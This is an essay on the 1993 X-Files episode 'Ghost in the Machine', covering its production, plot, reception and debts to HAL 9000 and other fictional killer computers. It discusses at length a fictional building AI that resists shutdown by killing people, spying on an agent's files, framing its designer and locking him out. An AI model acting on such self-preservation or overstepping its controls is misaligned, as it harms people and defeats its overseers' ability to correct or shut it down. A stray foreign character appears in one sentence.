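# The X-Files episode "Ghost in the Machine" (1993) and its building that kills to avoid shutdown

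## The episode and how it was made

"Ghost in the Machine" is the seventh episode of the first season of *The X-Files*, an American science fiction television series. The Fox network first broadcast the episode on 29 October 1993. Its villain is a computer that runs an office building, learns of a plan to shut it down and kills people to prevent the shutdown.

Chris Carter created *The X-Files*, in which two FBI agents investigate the Bureau's unexplained cases. Fox Mulder (David Duchovny) believes in the paranormal, and his partner Dana Scully (Gillian Anderson) is sceptical. Deep Throat (Jerry Hardin) is Mulder's secret informant inside the government. Some episodes advance a continuing story about extraterrestrials and an official conspiracy. Others, known as monster-of-the-week episodes, tell a self-contained case, and "Ghost in the Machine" is one of these. The m0vie blog's *The X-Files*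 (2013), a review of the episode, points out that in the autumn of 1993 the series had not yet settled how to separate its conspiracy plot from its self-contained cases, which helps to explain why Deep Throat and the Department of Defense appear in a story about a building that kills.

The original series ended in 2002, and The X-Files had run for nine seasons and produced two feature films before Fox revived it in January 2016 (Fortune, 2015). In October 2026, Disney announced a full series of a new version, according to *TXF Coogler/Yale project going to series*, a report on a fan site (orodromeus, 2026). It will follow a two-hour pilot directed by Ryan Coogler, with Jennifer Yale as showrunner.

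### Plot

Brad Wilczek (Rob LaBelle) founded the software company Eurisko and designed the Central Operating System, or COS, the computer that controls its headquarters in Crystal City, Virginia. He quarrels with his business partner, Benjamin Drake, and walks out. That night Drake writes a memo proposing to end the unprofitable COS project. The computer watches him write it through a security camera, traps him in a bathroom and electrocutes him. Jerry Lamana (Wayne Duvall), an FBI agent who used to be Mulder's partner, asks Mulder and Scully for help with the case. Scully matches Wilczek's voice to a phone call Drake received just before he died, and Lamana follows Wilczek to the Eurisko building to arrest him. Inside, Wilczek finds that the COS has learned to talk, then watches helplessly as it crashes the elevator with Lamana in it. Wilczek falsely confesses to the killing. Deep Throat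 tells Mulder that the COS is an artificial intelligence and that the Department of Defense wants it. In prison, Wilczek admits that he confessed to keep it from the government, and Mulder persuades him to write a virus that will destroy it. Mulder and Scully force their way into the building, where the systems engineer, Claude Peterson (Blu Mankuma), reveals that he works for the Defense Department and tries to stop them. Scully holds Peterson at gunpoint while Mulder loads the virus, and the COS shuts down. The government takes Wilczek into secret detention. In the last scene, Peterson's superiors give him six hours before he must destroy the machine, and the COS turns back on without anyone noticing.

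### Writing

Besides Carter himself, the첫 writing staff consisted of two pairs: Glen Morgan and James Wong, and Howard Gordon and Alex Gansa. Gordon and Gansa's biggest success until then had been the CBS series *Beauty and the Beast*. They had already written the fourth episode of *The X-Files*, "Conduit", in which a girl's disappearance forces Mulder to confront the loss of his own sister.

The two writers later described themselves as "not computer literate" and felt that the script had suffered for it. Snellgrove, in *Terrible X-Files Episode Actually Predicted The Future*, adds that they spent weeks researching computers before they wrote, though he gives no source. If he is right, the research shows mostly in the vocabulary, as when characters describe the COS as an "adaptive network", an accepted term for a system that learns. The ending is less careful. Mulder plugs in a device and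 lets it run, and this defeats a machine that has outwitted everyone in the building. The m0vie blog asks why such a clever computer could not refuse the program.

Gordon and Gansa put more work into Mulder. TV Obsessive's *The X-Files' "Ghost in the Machine" Is a Solid '90s Cyber Thriller* (2026) notes that the early episodes often bring in someone from the agents' past to give them a history quickly. "Squeeze", the third episode, did this with an ambitious former colleague of Scully's, and Lamana serves the same purpose for Mulder. He steals Mulder's psychological profile of the killer and presents it as his own, and Mulder, though angry, doesn't expose him. This gives viewers their first real look at the career Mulder gave up when he moved to the X-Files. Lamana's death also gives Mulder a personal reason to go after the COS, and the m0vie blog finds the friendship contrived because it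 supplies that motive.

### Direction and design

The script was awkward to direct because its monster has doors, elevators and security cameras instead of a body. Carter later conceded, in remarks that Snellgrove quotes, that "it's hard turning a building into a villain" and worried that the result was not cinematic.

Jerrold Freedman, an experienced television director who made only one other episode of the series, dealt with the problem largely through the camera. According to TV Obsessive, he shoots the early office scenes plainly, with simple staging, and changes the style as the COS extends its reach. An orange streetlight falls across Scully's wall just before her computer switches itself on. When Wilczek hurries through the Eurisko lobby, part of the shot comes from a black-and-white security monitor, so the audience sees him from the building's position. In the elevator, the chrome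 walls distort his reflection into shapes that are hardly human, and in the computer room Freedman switches to a handheld camera. He also relies heavily on the Dutch angle, a shot in which the camera is tilted sideways so that the horizon slopes. The m0vie blog puts the tilt at almost thirty degrees and notes that Freedman keeps it even while Scully crawls through an air vent.

The computer room is the oddest part of the design. It has four drab grey walls, a desk and a surprisingly small mainframe, with bulbs hanging on long cables from a high ceiling and purple light behind. The m0vie blog compares it to an undressed theatre stage. The same review argues that the writers' ignorance of computers helped the episode, because nobody was trying to reproduce a real machine room and so the place feels dreamlike. This reading is generous, but the set supports it, since the mainframe and the terminal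 are almost the only hardware a later viewer could use to date the room.

Several of the crew worked regularly on the series. Wrapped in Plastic (1994), a *Twin Peaks* magazine that devoted much of one issue to *The X-Files*, lists John S. Bartley as director of photography for every first-season episode after the pilot, Mark Snow as composer and James Coblentz as editor of this episode. It also shows Graeme Murray taking over as art director with "Ghost in the Machine", the seventh episode. Snow wrote a looping electronic score for the episode, and his synthesizers give way to a piercing buzz during the agents' final climb through the building.

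### Filming in Burnaby

Crews shot the series in and around Vancouver, British Columbia, and sent the footage to Los Angeles for editing, sound and effects. For the Eurisko headquarters, they used the Metrotower complex in Burnaby, a city next to Vancouver. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service, Canada's domestic intelligence agency, had offices in the building. Once the crew had set up its equipment, the actors barely had room to perform.

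The script originally sent Scully into an elevator shaft for the climax, but the sequence would have cost too much, so the production replaced it at the last minute with one in an air shaft. In the finished episode, the COS cuts the building's power, Scully climbs into the ventilation system to get past a locked door, and the air current drags her towards a giant fan, which she destroys with her gun. The m0vie blog calls this "the Bruce Willis thing", after *Die Hard* (1988), whose hero crawls through the ducts of an office tower. The air shaft works well for the story because the COS controls the ventilation, so the agents are still fighting the building as well as climbing through it.

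### Broadcast and novelisation

Fox showed *The X-Files* on Friday nights, and "Ghost in the Machine" aired on 29 October 1993, the Friday before Halloween. The episode earned a household rating of 5.9 and a share of 11 from Nielsen, the company that measures American television audiences. The rating means that 5.9 percent of all homes with a television set watched the episode, and the share means that 11 percent of homes with a set switched on at the time did.

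That came to 5.6 million households, or 5.9 percent of the about 95 million American homes with television. Dividing the rating by the share shows that a little over half of those homes had a set on. The number of individual viewers was presumably larger, since the ratings count households.

In 1997 HarperTrophy published a young adult novel by Les Martin, also titled *Ghost in the Machine*, based on Gordon and Gansa's teleplay.

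### Two borrowed names

The episode takes its title from *The Ghost in the Machine*, a 1967 book by Arthur Koestler. Koestler took the phrase from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who coined it in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) as a term of abuse for mind-body dualism. This doctrine, associated with René Descartes, holds that a person consists of a physical body and a separate, non-physical mind that inhabits and controls it.

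Ryle thought dualism rested on what he called a category mistake. He imagined a visitor to Oxford who tours the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor assumes it is another building, when it is the way the buildings he has seen are organised. In Ryle's view, dualists make the same error about people. After describing what someone does, and how intelligently, they look for a hidden thing, the mind, that must be causing it. Koestler disagreed with much of this and used the phrase "ghost in the machine" to argue that human self-destructiveness arises from older parts of the brain overpowering newer ones.

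Neither argument figures in the plot. The writers use the phrase almost literally, to mean a machine with somebody in it, which is the picture Ryle argued against. The title was an obvious choice for the subject, and an unrelated 1993 feature film with Karen Allen has the same name.

The company's name, *Eurisko*, comes from the Greek for "I discover" and was already the name of a real AI program by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Lenat began work on it at Carnegie Mellon University in 1976 and continued at Stanford from 1978. An earlier program of his, the Automated Mathematician, was confined to a single field, and he wanted one that could move between fields. The new program used heuristics, or rules of thumb, about which lines of search were worth pursuing. Some of these heuristics concerned other heuristics, so the program could alter its own rules and make new ones. By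 Lenat's account, it produced nothing good for the first five years. It improved after he rebuilt it around a new way of representing knowledge, which made it much easier for the program to create and modify rules. He then applied it to several fields, including computer chip design.

Lenat's program Eurisko became famous for winning a contest based on the role-playing game *Traveller*, in which players design fleets of starships under a fixed set of rules. Lenat used it to enter the American championship in 1981 and won with 96 ships, most of them stationary and lightly armoured with many small weapons. The organisers then rewrote the rules extensively. In 1982 Eurisko found that the new rules allowed players to destroy their own ships, which made much the same strategy workable again. It won a second time. Officials said they would abolish the championship if it won once more, and Lenat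 withdrew it. The victories brought him to the attention of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which paid for much of his later work.

No known statement by Gansa or Gordon explains why they chose the name, so the allusion to Lenat's program is likely but unconfirmed. The evidence for it is circumstantial but fairly good. *Scientific American* printed a picture of the program running in 1984, and a Time-Life book on artificial intelligence covered it in 1986. Two writers new to computers might well have read publications like these. The COS also closely resembles Lenat's program, in that it goes beyond what its designer gave it, as when it acquires speech, and the Defense Department wants it. But a Greek word for discovery would suit any software company, and nobody in the story mentions Lenat.

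### The end of an AI winter

Lenat's Eurisko dates from a more hopeful period in AI than the episode does. Goody and Mackay (2023) observe in *Artificial intelligence, surveillance and the (post-)human in The X-Files* that Fox broadcast "Ghost in the Machine" at the end of the "AI winter" of the 1980s and early 1990s, when funding for AI and interest in it both fell. The public also had little experience of networked computers. Snellgrove notes that the World Wide Web was only two years old and that audiences had learned from *Terminator 2* (1991) to imagine a killer AI as a metal skeleton. He concludes that fans found the episode's premise outlandish. This is plausible, but he cites no reviews or letters from 1993.

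Television audiences would have heard of few developments in AI at the time, so Gansa and Gordon tied their machine to the older history of computing. Wilczek followed the rock band the Grateful Dead before he started Eurisko in his parents' garage. Goody and Mackay read his story as a familiar one about American computing, in which an invention with roots in the Californian counterculture of the 1960s passes to big business, represented by Drake, and then to the military. TV Obsessive is more skeptical of Wilczek's ideals, since he lives in a mansion, has a 1950s Corvette and treats Eastern philosophy as another possession.

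Wilczek's objection to the military, at least, is sincere. In prison he compares himself to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb, and tells Mulder that Oppenheimer's mistake "was in sharing it with an immoral government". When Mulder objects that Wilczek would rather let the machine kill again than let the government have it, Wilczek calls that "the lesser of two evils".

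## How the building resists being shut down

The COS has no body, so it resists shutdown with the office building's equipment. According to Goody and Mackay, it controls the doors, lights, air conditioning, elevators, video monitors and electricity. It sees through cameras all over the building, and a glowing red light on the lens shows when it is watching. It can also reach people at home through a telephone line.

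### The murder of Benjamin Drake

A camera in Drake's office lets the COS read his memo as he writes it. To attack him, it has to get him behind a door it can lock. In the recap by Toofunzone (2011), an overflowing tap draws him into the bathroom. Mulder later finds the bathroom telephone off the hook and guesses that a call lured Drake in, but in TV Obsessive's account, the call comes when he is already there. The voice on the line is a speaking clock.

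Then the lights go out, the door locks, and it rejects Drake's identity card. He tries a manual override key, which is meant to let a person open the door whatever the computer does. The COS has counted on this and electrified the lock, and the current kills him. His death removes the executive who wanted the project closed, but it also brings the FBI into the building.

The telephone call leads the investigators to the wrong suspect. Scully repeatedly plays a recording of one of Wilczek's speeches, stopping at the word "Eastern", until she can match his voice to the speaking clock. TV Obsessive interprets this as a deliberate frame by the computer, which also keeps the phone records she relies on. Eurisko's own list of people capable of the murder contains only Wilczek's name. The false trail could mislead viewers too. The Lost in the Movies reviewer (2018), who was new to the series, thought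 Wilczek was too obvious a culprit and decided that Lamana had set him up, and believed this until about the time Lamana stepped into the elevator.

### Scully's telephone number

On the agents' first visit to Eurisko, the COS stalls their elevator. Scully calls the front desk for help and gives her name. The computer records it, searches for her home telephone number and restarts the elevator, as Heathens of Television's *The X-Files, S1E7* (2017) describes. The delay harms nobody and looks like an ordinary fault, but the COS can now follow Scully beyond the range of its cameras.

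The COS soon turns on Scully's home computer after she has finished her report and copies her files by modem. The m0vie blog notes a few phrases visible on the screen, including a line about Vietnam, which refers to a quarrel between Wilczek and his father, and a suggestion of "Oedipal rage" as a motive for murder. The COS can therefore learn that the FBI suspects a man of the murder it committed. The episode never shows it using this knowledge, so the theft adds more to the suspense than to the plot.

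The COS harms itself when it breaks into Scully's computer a second time. Until then, Scully's disbelief has protected it, because she thinks Wilczek is guilty and has told Mulder that he is looking for "something that isn't there". Late one night her phone rings, she hears only static, and she runs to her computer to find her reports scrolling up the screen. She learns that the connection comes from inside the Eurisko building, which gives her the evidence she lacked, and she goes there to help Mulder. Jess Lynde points out a technical slip in a review for Doux Reviews (2009). If the modem was using Scully's telephone line, Scully would have needed a second line to have the call traced.

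### Wilczek locked out, Lamana killed

Wilczek fails to get into the COS from his home computer, so he drives to the building and tries to take back control from the computer room. The COS lowers his level of access and tells him that this "is now at the discretion of the operating system", a line that AVNetwork's *'It's the Machine!'* quotes. It speaks through a voice synthesiser that he never gave it. Wilczek is unhurt, but he has lost his authority over the machine he was best able to shut down.

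Lamana arrives soon afterwards, shows his badge and takes the elevator up. As he passes the floor marked 14, which is really the thirteenth, pictures of him from the elevator's camera fill the screens in front of Wilczek. The COS drops the elevator, and its voice announces, "Program executed."

### The agents break in

Mulder and Scully try to enter the garage in a car with a Eurisko licence plate, but the COS brings the gate down on the car. They take the stairs, where the COS has nothing to operate, and come to a security door with an electrified lock, the same trap that killed Drake. They expect it, and Scully has to find a way round the door through the air shaft.

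These obstacles delay the agents and finally separate them, but Peterson, the systems engineer, gets Mulder to the computer room. Once the virus begins to work, the COS can do little except talk. Goody and Mackay quote it as begging "don't do this Brad", then repeating the name and asking "why" as its voice breaks up, in an allusion to the disconnection of HAL 9000. Lost in the Movies also reports a last "Goodbye, Brad". But Brad Wilczek, who designed the COS, is in prison, and Mulder is the one destroying it. Perhaps the machine recognises Wilczek's work in the virus, or perhaps his is the only name it knows to use. The script leaves this open, but the mistake, if it is one, makes the plea sadder.

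### Self-preservation as a motive

Mulder concludes that the COS killed to avoid being switched off, because he takes it to be sentient and considers self-preservation "the primary instinct of all sentient beings". That is the wording Goody and Mackay quote, while AVNetwork has "the most primary instinct".

The story partly supports him on the first point. AVNetwork quotes a description of the COS as "a computer that actually thinks", and Wilczek eventually confirms to Mulder that it is self-aware. The second point is weaker. Animals have an instinct to survive because they descend from animals that survived, and a computer designed to manage an office has no such ancestry. Mulder treats the instinct as part of having a mind. He doesn't consider that a machine with no fear of death might still resist shutdown because it couldn't do its job while switched off. Later AI researchers examined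 this possibility closely.

Self-preservation explains Drake's murder well. The COS learns of a specific threat to its existence and kills the person behind the threat the same night, and Wilczek gives the same reason for the killing. The surveillance of Scully also makes sense as a precaution, even though the second intrusion backfires.

Lamana's death is harder to explain as self-preservation. He had come to arrest Wilczek, the one person then trying to regain control of the COS, so letting him do it would have helped the machine. Wilczek was also the greater threat, yet the COS had let him ride the elevator safely up to the computer room a few minutes earlier.

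The killing may complete the frame that began with the telephone call, since Wilczek is sitting at the controls when Lamana dies and is arrested as a result. The COS would then need Wilczek alive to take the blame. This reading fits the events, but it requires the COS to think that killing a federal agent will make the FBI less interested in the building. Lynde asks why Lamana didn't arrest Wilczek at his house, and wonders whether the writers simply needed him at Eurisko for the elevator crash. That seems more likely, since no one in the episode works out what the COS gained.

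Darren Mooney, in his m0vie blog review, complains that the script gives the COS no motive beyond "it doesn't want to die and maybe it's sociopathic". He sees a hint of something richer in the "Oedipal rage" of Scully's notes, which would make the COS a child turning against its father, Wilczek. It does take Wilczek's authority and let him be blamed for its crimes. But it never attacks him, and it calls to him at the end, so the episode only suggests this idea. The COS's other lines give the audience very little to interpret. Lynde quotes "File opened" and "File deleted" as examples and finds them more comical than sinister, and the COS reports a man's death in the same manner.

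Mooney's complaint is fair if the COS is judged as a character, but having a single motive weakens it less as a threat. Drake isn't cruel to the COS and has no idea that it could object. It kills him simply because he is closing a project that loses money.

### Wilczek's false confession

The COS also survives as long as it does because people protect it, starting with its designer, Wilczek. He saw the machine kill Lamana and knows he can no longer control it, yet he protects it the next day by confessing to murder.

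Wilczek falsely confesses to keep the technology from the government. His confession makes the case look like an ordinary murder in which he used the COS as a weapon, and it hides the evidence that the machine acted for itself, a capability the Defense Department would want. But it also leaves the COS running and gives the police no reason to switch it off. The confession fails to protect the technology anyway, because the department already knows about it. When Mulder drives to Wilczek's house, government agents turn him away and tell him that the case is a "Code 5" Defense Department investigation. He has to go to Deep Throat to learn why.

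Wilczek compares himself to Oppenheimer, who he says "spent the rest of his life regretting he'd ever glimpsed an atom". Mulder replies that Oppenheimer may have regretted his actions but "never denied responsibility" for them. This is a good answer to Wilczek, who has avoided responsibility for the machine by confessing to the two killings it committed. Wilczek answers that Oppenheimer loved the work, and promises not to repeat Oppenheimer's mistake of sharing it.

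The comparison with Oppenheimer flatters Wilczek a little. Oppenheimer worked for the government from the start and his bomb did what its makers intended, whereas Wilczek built a system to run an office and lost control of it. But the comparison does explain why he is willing to risk the lives of more people in the building, who have had no say in the matter. He expects a military version of the COS to do far more harm than the COS can do in one building.

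TV Obsessive also criticises Wilczek's judgement of people, noting that he avoids those who value his work for its destructive power and allies himself with those who can't understand it. Drake was one of those who couldn't understand it, and saw only an unprofitable product. AVNetwork, which serves audiovisual installers, draws a milder lesson and asks its readers how far they are responsible when a system they built goes wrong.

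Mulder resolves the dilemma by proposing to destroy the COS, which would stop the killing and leave the government nothing to take. Wilczek had seen only a choice between two owners for his machine. He agrees to write the virus, even though it means losing his invention.

### Peterson and the Defense Department

On the agents' first visit, Claude Peterson shows them the scene of Drake's murder and explains how the system works. At the end he pretends to help Mulder load the virus, then draws a gun. He is there to secure the COS for the Defense Department. When asked who employs him, he says only that "our paychecks are signed by the same person".

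Mooney finds the twist forced. He thinks the script has run out of things for the machine to do and brings in a human threat to fill the last few minutes, because Mulder pressing an off switch would make a dull climax. Lynde, who disliked the episode and found most of it obvious, admits that Peterson surprised her. Mooney is right about the timing, but the idea behind the scene is strong. Every barrier that the COS can raise has failed by this point, and the last obstacle to the shutdown is Peterson, who knows that the machine kills and wants it anyway. He defends the COS because it is valuable, though it did not recruit him.

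The department loses the machine but still has its designer, and it wants him to develop artificial intelligence for military use. When Mulder asks Deep Throat what else he could have done, Deep Throat answers that there was nothing, "unless you were willing to let the technology survive". Mooney concludes that the authorities always win in *The X-Files* because they don't share Mulder's scruples. Mulder's plan used a virus to erase the COS from its computer, but Wilczek still knew how to build another, and destroying the first one made him more valuable.

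### The virus and the ending

The virus is the weakest part of the plot. The COS has blocked its designer's access from both his home computer and the terminal beside the machine, yet it runs a hostile program that Mulder brings into the room. Mooney objects to this, and little in the script answers his objection.

The episode does not explain why the COS, which foresaw Drake's override key, has no defence against the program Wilczek writes in prison, even though this was the most predictable attack. Wilczek knew the system better than anyone and might have kept a weakness in reserve, and the COS had no cameras in his cell to watch him write the program. But if he had known of a weakness, he would presumably have used it when he was in the computer room and Lamana was on his way up.

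In the final scene, the virus turns out not to have worked completely. Deep Throat has assured Mulder that no trace of the program remains and that Defense Department scientists have examined the hardware without success. But Peterson and his team are still trying to revive it before their deadline. He mutters that he will work the thing out "even if it kills me", and a light on the mainframe comes on behind him.

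Mooney dismisses the scene as the usual "or is it?" ending, and the episode doesn't explain how any of the COS survived. Still, the scene puts the machine back where it started, watching a man who has orders to end it and doesn't know it can see him.

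## The debt to HAL 9000 and the episode's reputation

Critics have compared the COS with HAL 9000 since the 1990s, and their opinion of "Ghost in the Machine" often depends on how much the resemblance bothers them. HAL is the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick directed and co-wrote with Arthur C. Clarke. Goody and Mackay credit the film with establishing the popular image of the menacing sentient computer, so any later fictional machine that killed to stay switched on was likely to be compared with HAL.

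### HAL in the film and in Clarke's books

HAL runs the *Discovery*, a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three scientists travel in hibernation. HAL plays chess with Poole, asks to see Bowman's drawings and assures a television interviewer that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake. Then it predicts a part in the ship's antenna will fail. The astronauts retrieve the part and find nothing wrong with it, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL is wrong. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, a small craft for work outside the ship, where HAL can't hear them. They agree to put the part back and to disconnect HAL if the part doesn't fail, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

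When Poole goes out to replace the part, HAL uses his pod to kill him. While Bowman is out in another pod to recover the body, HAL switches off the life support of the three sleeping scientists. It then refuses to let Bowman back in, telling him that it knows about the plan to disconnect it and that the mission is too important for him to put at risk. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock, goes to HAL's memory room and removes the modules one at a time.

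A recorded message then reveals the true purpose of the voyage, which is to follow a signal that an alien object on the Moon sent towards Jupiter. HAL had known this, but the two astronauts had not. Kubrick leaves viewers to decide what the secret had to do with the killings. HAL may have malfunctioned, or invented the fault in the antenna, or believed that it was protecting the mission.

Clarke explained HAL's behavior in his novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, published in the same year as the film. HAL's designers had built it to give accurate information, but officials then ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from Bowman and Poole. The strain of deceiving them caused its errors. It became violent when threatened with disconnection because it had never slept and thought being switched off meant death. Clarke again blamed conflicting orders in a sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982).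 No character in the 1968 film gives this explanation, though people often retell it as part of *2001*.

Gansa and Gordon borrowed from the film, not from Clarke's novel, which lacks the lip-reading scene that is the model for the COS watching Drake at his desk. In Clarke's version, people damaged HAL by giving it contradictory orders, and clearer instructions might have prevented the deaths. The COS has no contradictory orders and shows no sign of a fault before Drake decides to close the project. Clearer instructions would not have saved him unless they had told the COS to accept being switched off.

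### What the COS shares with HAL

HAL and the COS both learn of the plan to shut them down by watching people who think they are alone. The scene is more frightening in *2001* because Bowman and Poole already suspect HAL and have tried to hide from it. Drake takes no precautions, so the COS needs only a camera pointed at his screen.

The red light on the COS's cameras is the most visible borrowing. Goody and Mackay compare it with HAL's eye, a dark lens with a glowing red point at its centre. *The X-Files* used the image again in 2018, in an episode about household smart devices. TV Obsessive instead calls the lights on the COS's mainframe, which move around a dark middle, an inversion of HAL's eye. Mooney thinks Freedman films the Eurisko tower like the "obelisk" in *2001*, the black object on the Moon, though this allusion has nothing to do with HAL and adds only menace.

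HAL and the COS differ more in what they say than in how they sound. Goody and Mackay describe both voices as a flat monotone, and neither machine sounds angry when it kills. But HAL talks from its first scene and stays courteous even while leaving Bowman to die, which makes the violence worse. The COS starts to speak halfway through the episode, and most of what it says could appear in a system log.

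HAL and the COS also kill with equipment that people trusted them to run, and both try to keep their enemies outside. HAL runs the ship's pod, life support and doors, while the COS runs the building's locks, elevator and ventilation system. Bowman gets in through the emergency airlock, and Mulder and Scully take the stairs, which are routes the computers don't control.

The episode imitates *2001* most closely at the end. HAL asks Bowman to stop, tells him that it is afraid and that its mind is going, and sings "Daisy Bell", a song from its earliest training, as its voice slows. The COS pleads with "Brad" while its voice breaks up. Awards Daily's *X-Files Flashback* likens these cries to HAL's, and TV Obsessive calls the shutdown a nod to *2001*. Kubrick's scene is much stronger, partly because Bowman has to take the time to disconnect HAL piece by piece and listen to the result, whereas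 Mulder loads a program and waits.

### What the episode changed

An office building is a less frightening place to be trapped than a spaceship. The *Discovery*'s crew can't leave, and they need HAL to keep them alive, so disconnecting it is dangerous. Most people at Eurisko go home at night, so the COS has to catch its victims one at a time, in a bathroom or an elevator, and the agents have to break into the building before it can seriously threaten them. The office does have the advantage of being familiar, since many viewers took an elevator at work.

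HAL's designer never appears in *2001*, but Wilczek is in much of the episode, which gives it a problem that Kubrick's film doesn't have. The man who best understands the machine is also the most reluctant to destroy it. Officials in *2001* leave HAL to guard a secret, while those in "Ghost in the Machine" want to own the computer after they know that it kills. This is the most original part of the story, and it suits a series about official conspiracies. Mooney thinks the writers handle it better than Carter handled the cover-up in "The Jersey Devil", two episodes earlier, because an alliance between government and big business is an old and believable subject of American paranoia.

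The COS differs from HAL most in personality. Viewers of *2001* spend about an hour with HAL and can't be sure whether it is lying, mistaken or afraid. The COS has one motive and very few lines. When it begs for its life, the borrowed plea has less effect than in the film because the episode has given viewers little reason to care whether it lives.

### Proteus and other forerunners

The episode also draws on *Demon Seed* (1977), which Donald Cammell directed from a 1973 novel by Dean Koontz. In the film, a computer called Proteus takes over its creator's automated house, imprisons his wife, Susan, and forcibly impregnates her because it wants a child. Goody and Mackay point out that Proteus, like the COS, acts on human bodies through the building around them, by locking doors and controlling the rooms. Proteus also has the red camera eye and the flat voice.

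The COS's interest in Scully probably owes more to Proteus than to HAL. Mooney says the COS stalks her, and he wonders whether ringing her at night with modem noise is a computer's version of heavy breathing. Goody and Mackay consider the parallel limited because the COS wants only to preserve itself and is not obsessed with Scully. They add that the invasion of her privacy and the danger to her body anticipate a later storyline, in which she finds a microchip in her neck and develops cancer.

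Byzantium Shores' *X-Files Case Report* (2011), a blog review that finds the episode derivative, names two more possible sources. One is the Master Control Program in *Tron* (1982), which runs a software company's computers and bullies the executive nominally in charge of it. The other is the M-5 in "The Ultimate Computer", a *Star Trek* episode that aired in March 1968, a few weeks before *2001* opened. Starfleet installs the M-5 to run the starship *Enterprise*, and the machine kills a crewman during an attempt to disconnect it. Its designer, who is on board, defends it like a parent. Wilczek resembles him more than he resembles anyone in *2001*.

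HAL was the most famous of many killer computers in fiction by 1993. The X-Files was still trying out monsters from earlier stories, and the two episodes before "Ghost in the Machine" had also reworked familiar material, a wild creature in the woods and a poltergeist.

### The critics

The harshest review of "Ghost in the Machine" came from *Entertainment Weekly*, which gave the episode a D+ in its November 1996 guide to the first season. The guide described the premise and the COS as "unacknowledged *2001* rip-offs", complained of an "absence of humor" and called Deep Throat's appearance "gratuitous".

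It is unfair to call the debt "unacknowledged". The COS's last words imitate one of the best-known death scenes in science fiction, and a writer who wanted to hide a debt to Kubrick would have cut them. Other reviewers treated the allusion as open. Lynde, for instance, joked in 2009 that the theme of the week was "an ode to *2001*", though she found the execution poor. The complaint about humour is harder to answer, since any comedy the COS provides seems accidental.

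Keith Phipps gave the episode a B− at *The A.V. Club* in July 2008. He noticed the same resemblances as *Entertainment Weekly*, plus one to *Demon Seed*, and thought they worked, but he also thought the episode had dated badly. Bureau 42's reviewer was similarly relaxed about the resemblance to HAL, calling the episode a "take off" that is "fun, diverting, and not terribly deep". The reviewer enjoyed the murder as a locked-room mystery but thought that sentient AI is hard to make scary at all.

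Matt Haigh, writing for Den of Geek in October 2008, also found that the episode had aged badly and called the plot "formulaic". His main objection was that the audience sees from the opening that the computer is the killer, so the scenes in which the agents question Wilczek have no suspense. This is a stronger criticism than the charge of copying, because *2001* doesn't have the same weakness. HAL seems trustworthy for a long time, and the audience discovers the danger along with the crew. The Lost in the Movies reviewer, however, still suspected Lamana despite thinking of HAL as the most obvious reference. Haigh liked Mark Snow's score and, contrary to *Entertainment Weekly*, considered Deep Throat a highlight.

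The episode's most favourable reviewers mostly don't discuss its originality. *The Guardian* included it in a list of the 13 best episodes in July 2013, a surprising choice from about two hundred. In the same year, Mooney admitted that the episode was "a mess" with an uninspired plot and thin characters, but liked its "endearing weirdness", mainly in the camerawork, set and music. The wall of screens showing Lamana in the elevator reminds him of an Andy Warhol painting. None of this comes from HAL, so his defence holds even if the episode is derivative, but he is defending the work of Freedman and Snow more than the script.

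Andrew Cook went further for TV Obsessive in March 2026, calling it "an excellent episode". He praised the direction too, but also took the writing seriously as a study of technological idealists who can't reconcile their vision with the businesses they build. This reading puts Wilczek at the centre and makes the COS's lack of character matter less. It is probably the best case for the script, though it depends on viewers being more interested in a man who spends the climax in prison than in the machine the agents are fighting.

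Critics disagree widely about "Ghost in the Machine." The Awards Daily reviewer had just watched *WarGames* (1983), a film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer, and thought the episode was much worse. The reviewer called it the first real dud of the series.

### The makers' verdicts

Howard Gordon was harder on the episode than most of the critics. By the mid-1990s he was calling it one of his biggest disappointments and the worst episode of the first season. Snellgrove quotes him as saying that it was "completely unsuccessful" and that "it pretty much sucked". Gordon also worried that a murderous computer was "an old idea" and that he and Gansa had done nothing new with it.

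Gordon was more specific in a later interview that Mooney reproduces. He was most disappointed that the story had few surprises, "or even any", and felt "by-the-numbers", which is close to Haigh's complaint. Gordon had since told another AI story in his own series, *Strange World*, and thought it had the same weakness. He didn't know how he would do it differently and said he would think twice before trying again.

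Gordon regretted repeating an old idea, but Glen Morgan thought the episode should have borrowed more from HAL. In Ted Edwards's book *X-Files Confidential* (1996), Morgan said that parts of the episode worked but that the writers had been "a little too afraid of doing HAL". He thought the building needed "a scary personality".

Morgan's diagnosis fits the finished episode better. The writers kept HAL's recognisable eye, methods and death scene but left out the conversation that made HAL interesting, so the episode was blamed for imitation without gaining the main benefit. A more talkative COS might have earned an even lower grade from *Entertainment Weekly*, but it would have given Wilczek someone to argue with and the audience something to wonder about. It might also have supplied the surprises that Gordon found lacking, because it could have lied.

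James Wong, Morgan's writing partner, told Edwards that the episode was fun overall and had "some neat stuff at the end", but he found the ending visually unsatisfying and disliked the way Mulder destroys the machine. He may have wanted something closer to the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which Bowman slowly disconnects HAL's memory modules.

Chris Carter's opinion of the episode seems to have changed. In Edwards's book he supported it, praised its action scenes and said that the script helped define an X-File by showing that a case need not be paranormal. Snellgrove reports that Carter had doubts about turning a building into a villain, and quotes him as saying "I don't know what happened with that episode" and calling the story itself "perfectly good". Snellgrove places these remarks after Carter's early praise but gives no date, interviewer or publication for them, so his account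 is the only evidence that Carter changed his mind. The remarks are still consistent with the earlier praise, since Carter could admire the idea and the action while thinking that a building made a poor monster.

### "Kill Switch"

*The X-Files* didn't return to artificial intelligence until "Kill Switch", the eleventh episode of the fifth season, which Fox broadcast on 15 February 1998. The novelists William Gibson and Tom Maddox wrote it. Gibson had helped create cyberpunk, a branch of science fiction about hackers, computer networks and bodies altered by technology. Rob Bowman directed the episode, which took 22 days to film and was the most expensive the series made in Vancouver. About 18 million people watched it.

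A programmer called Donald Gelman has released a set of interlocking viruses onto the internet to evolve. They become an intelligence that, like the COS, kills people who threaten it, but it has no red eye or voice. Goody and Mackay observe that it has no name either, and that viewers know it only by what it does. Gelman's colleague Esther Nairn calls it "wildlife loose on the net". She says she cared for it and weaned it, until one day it stopped answering.

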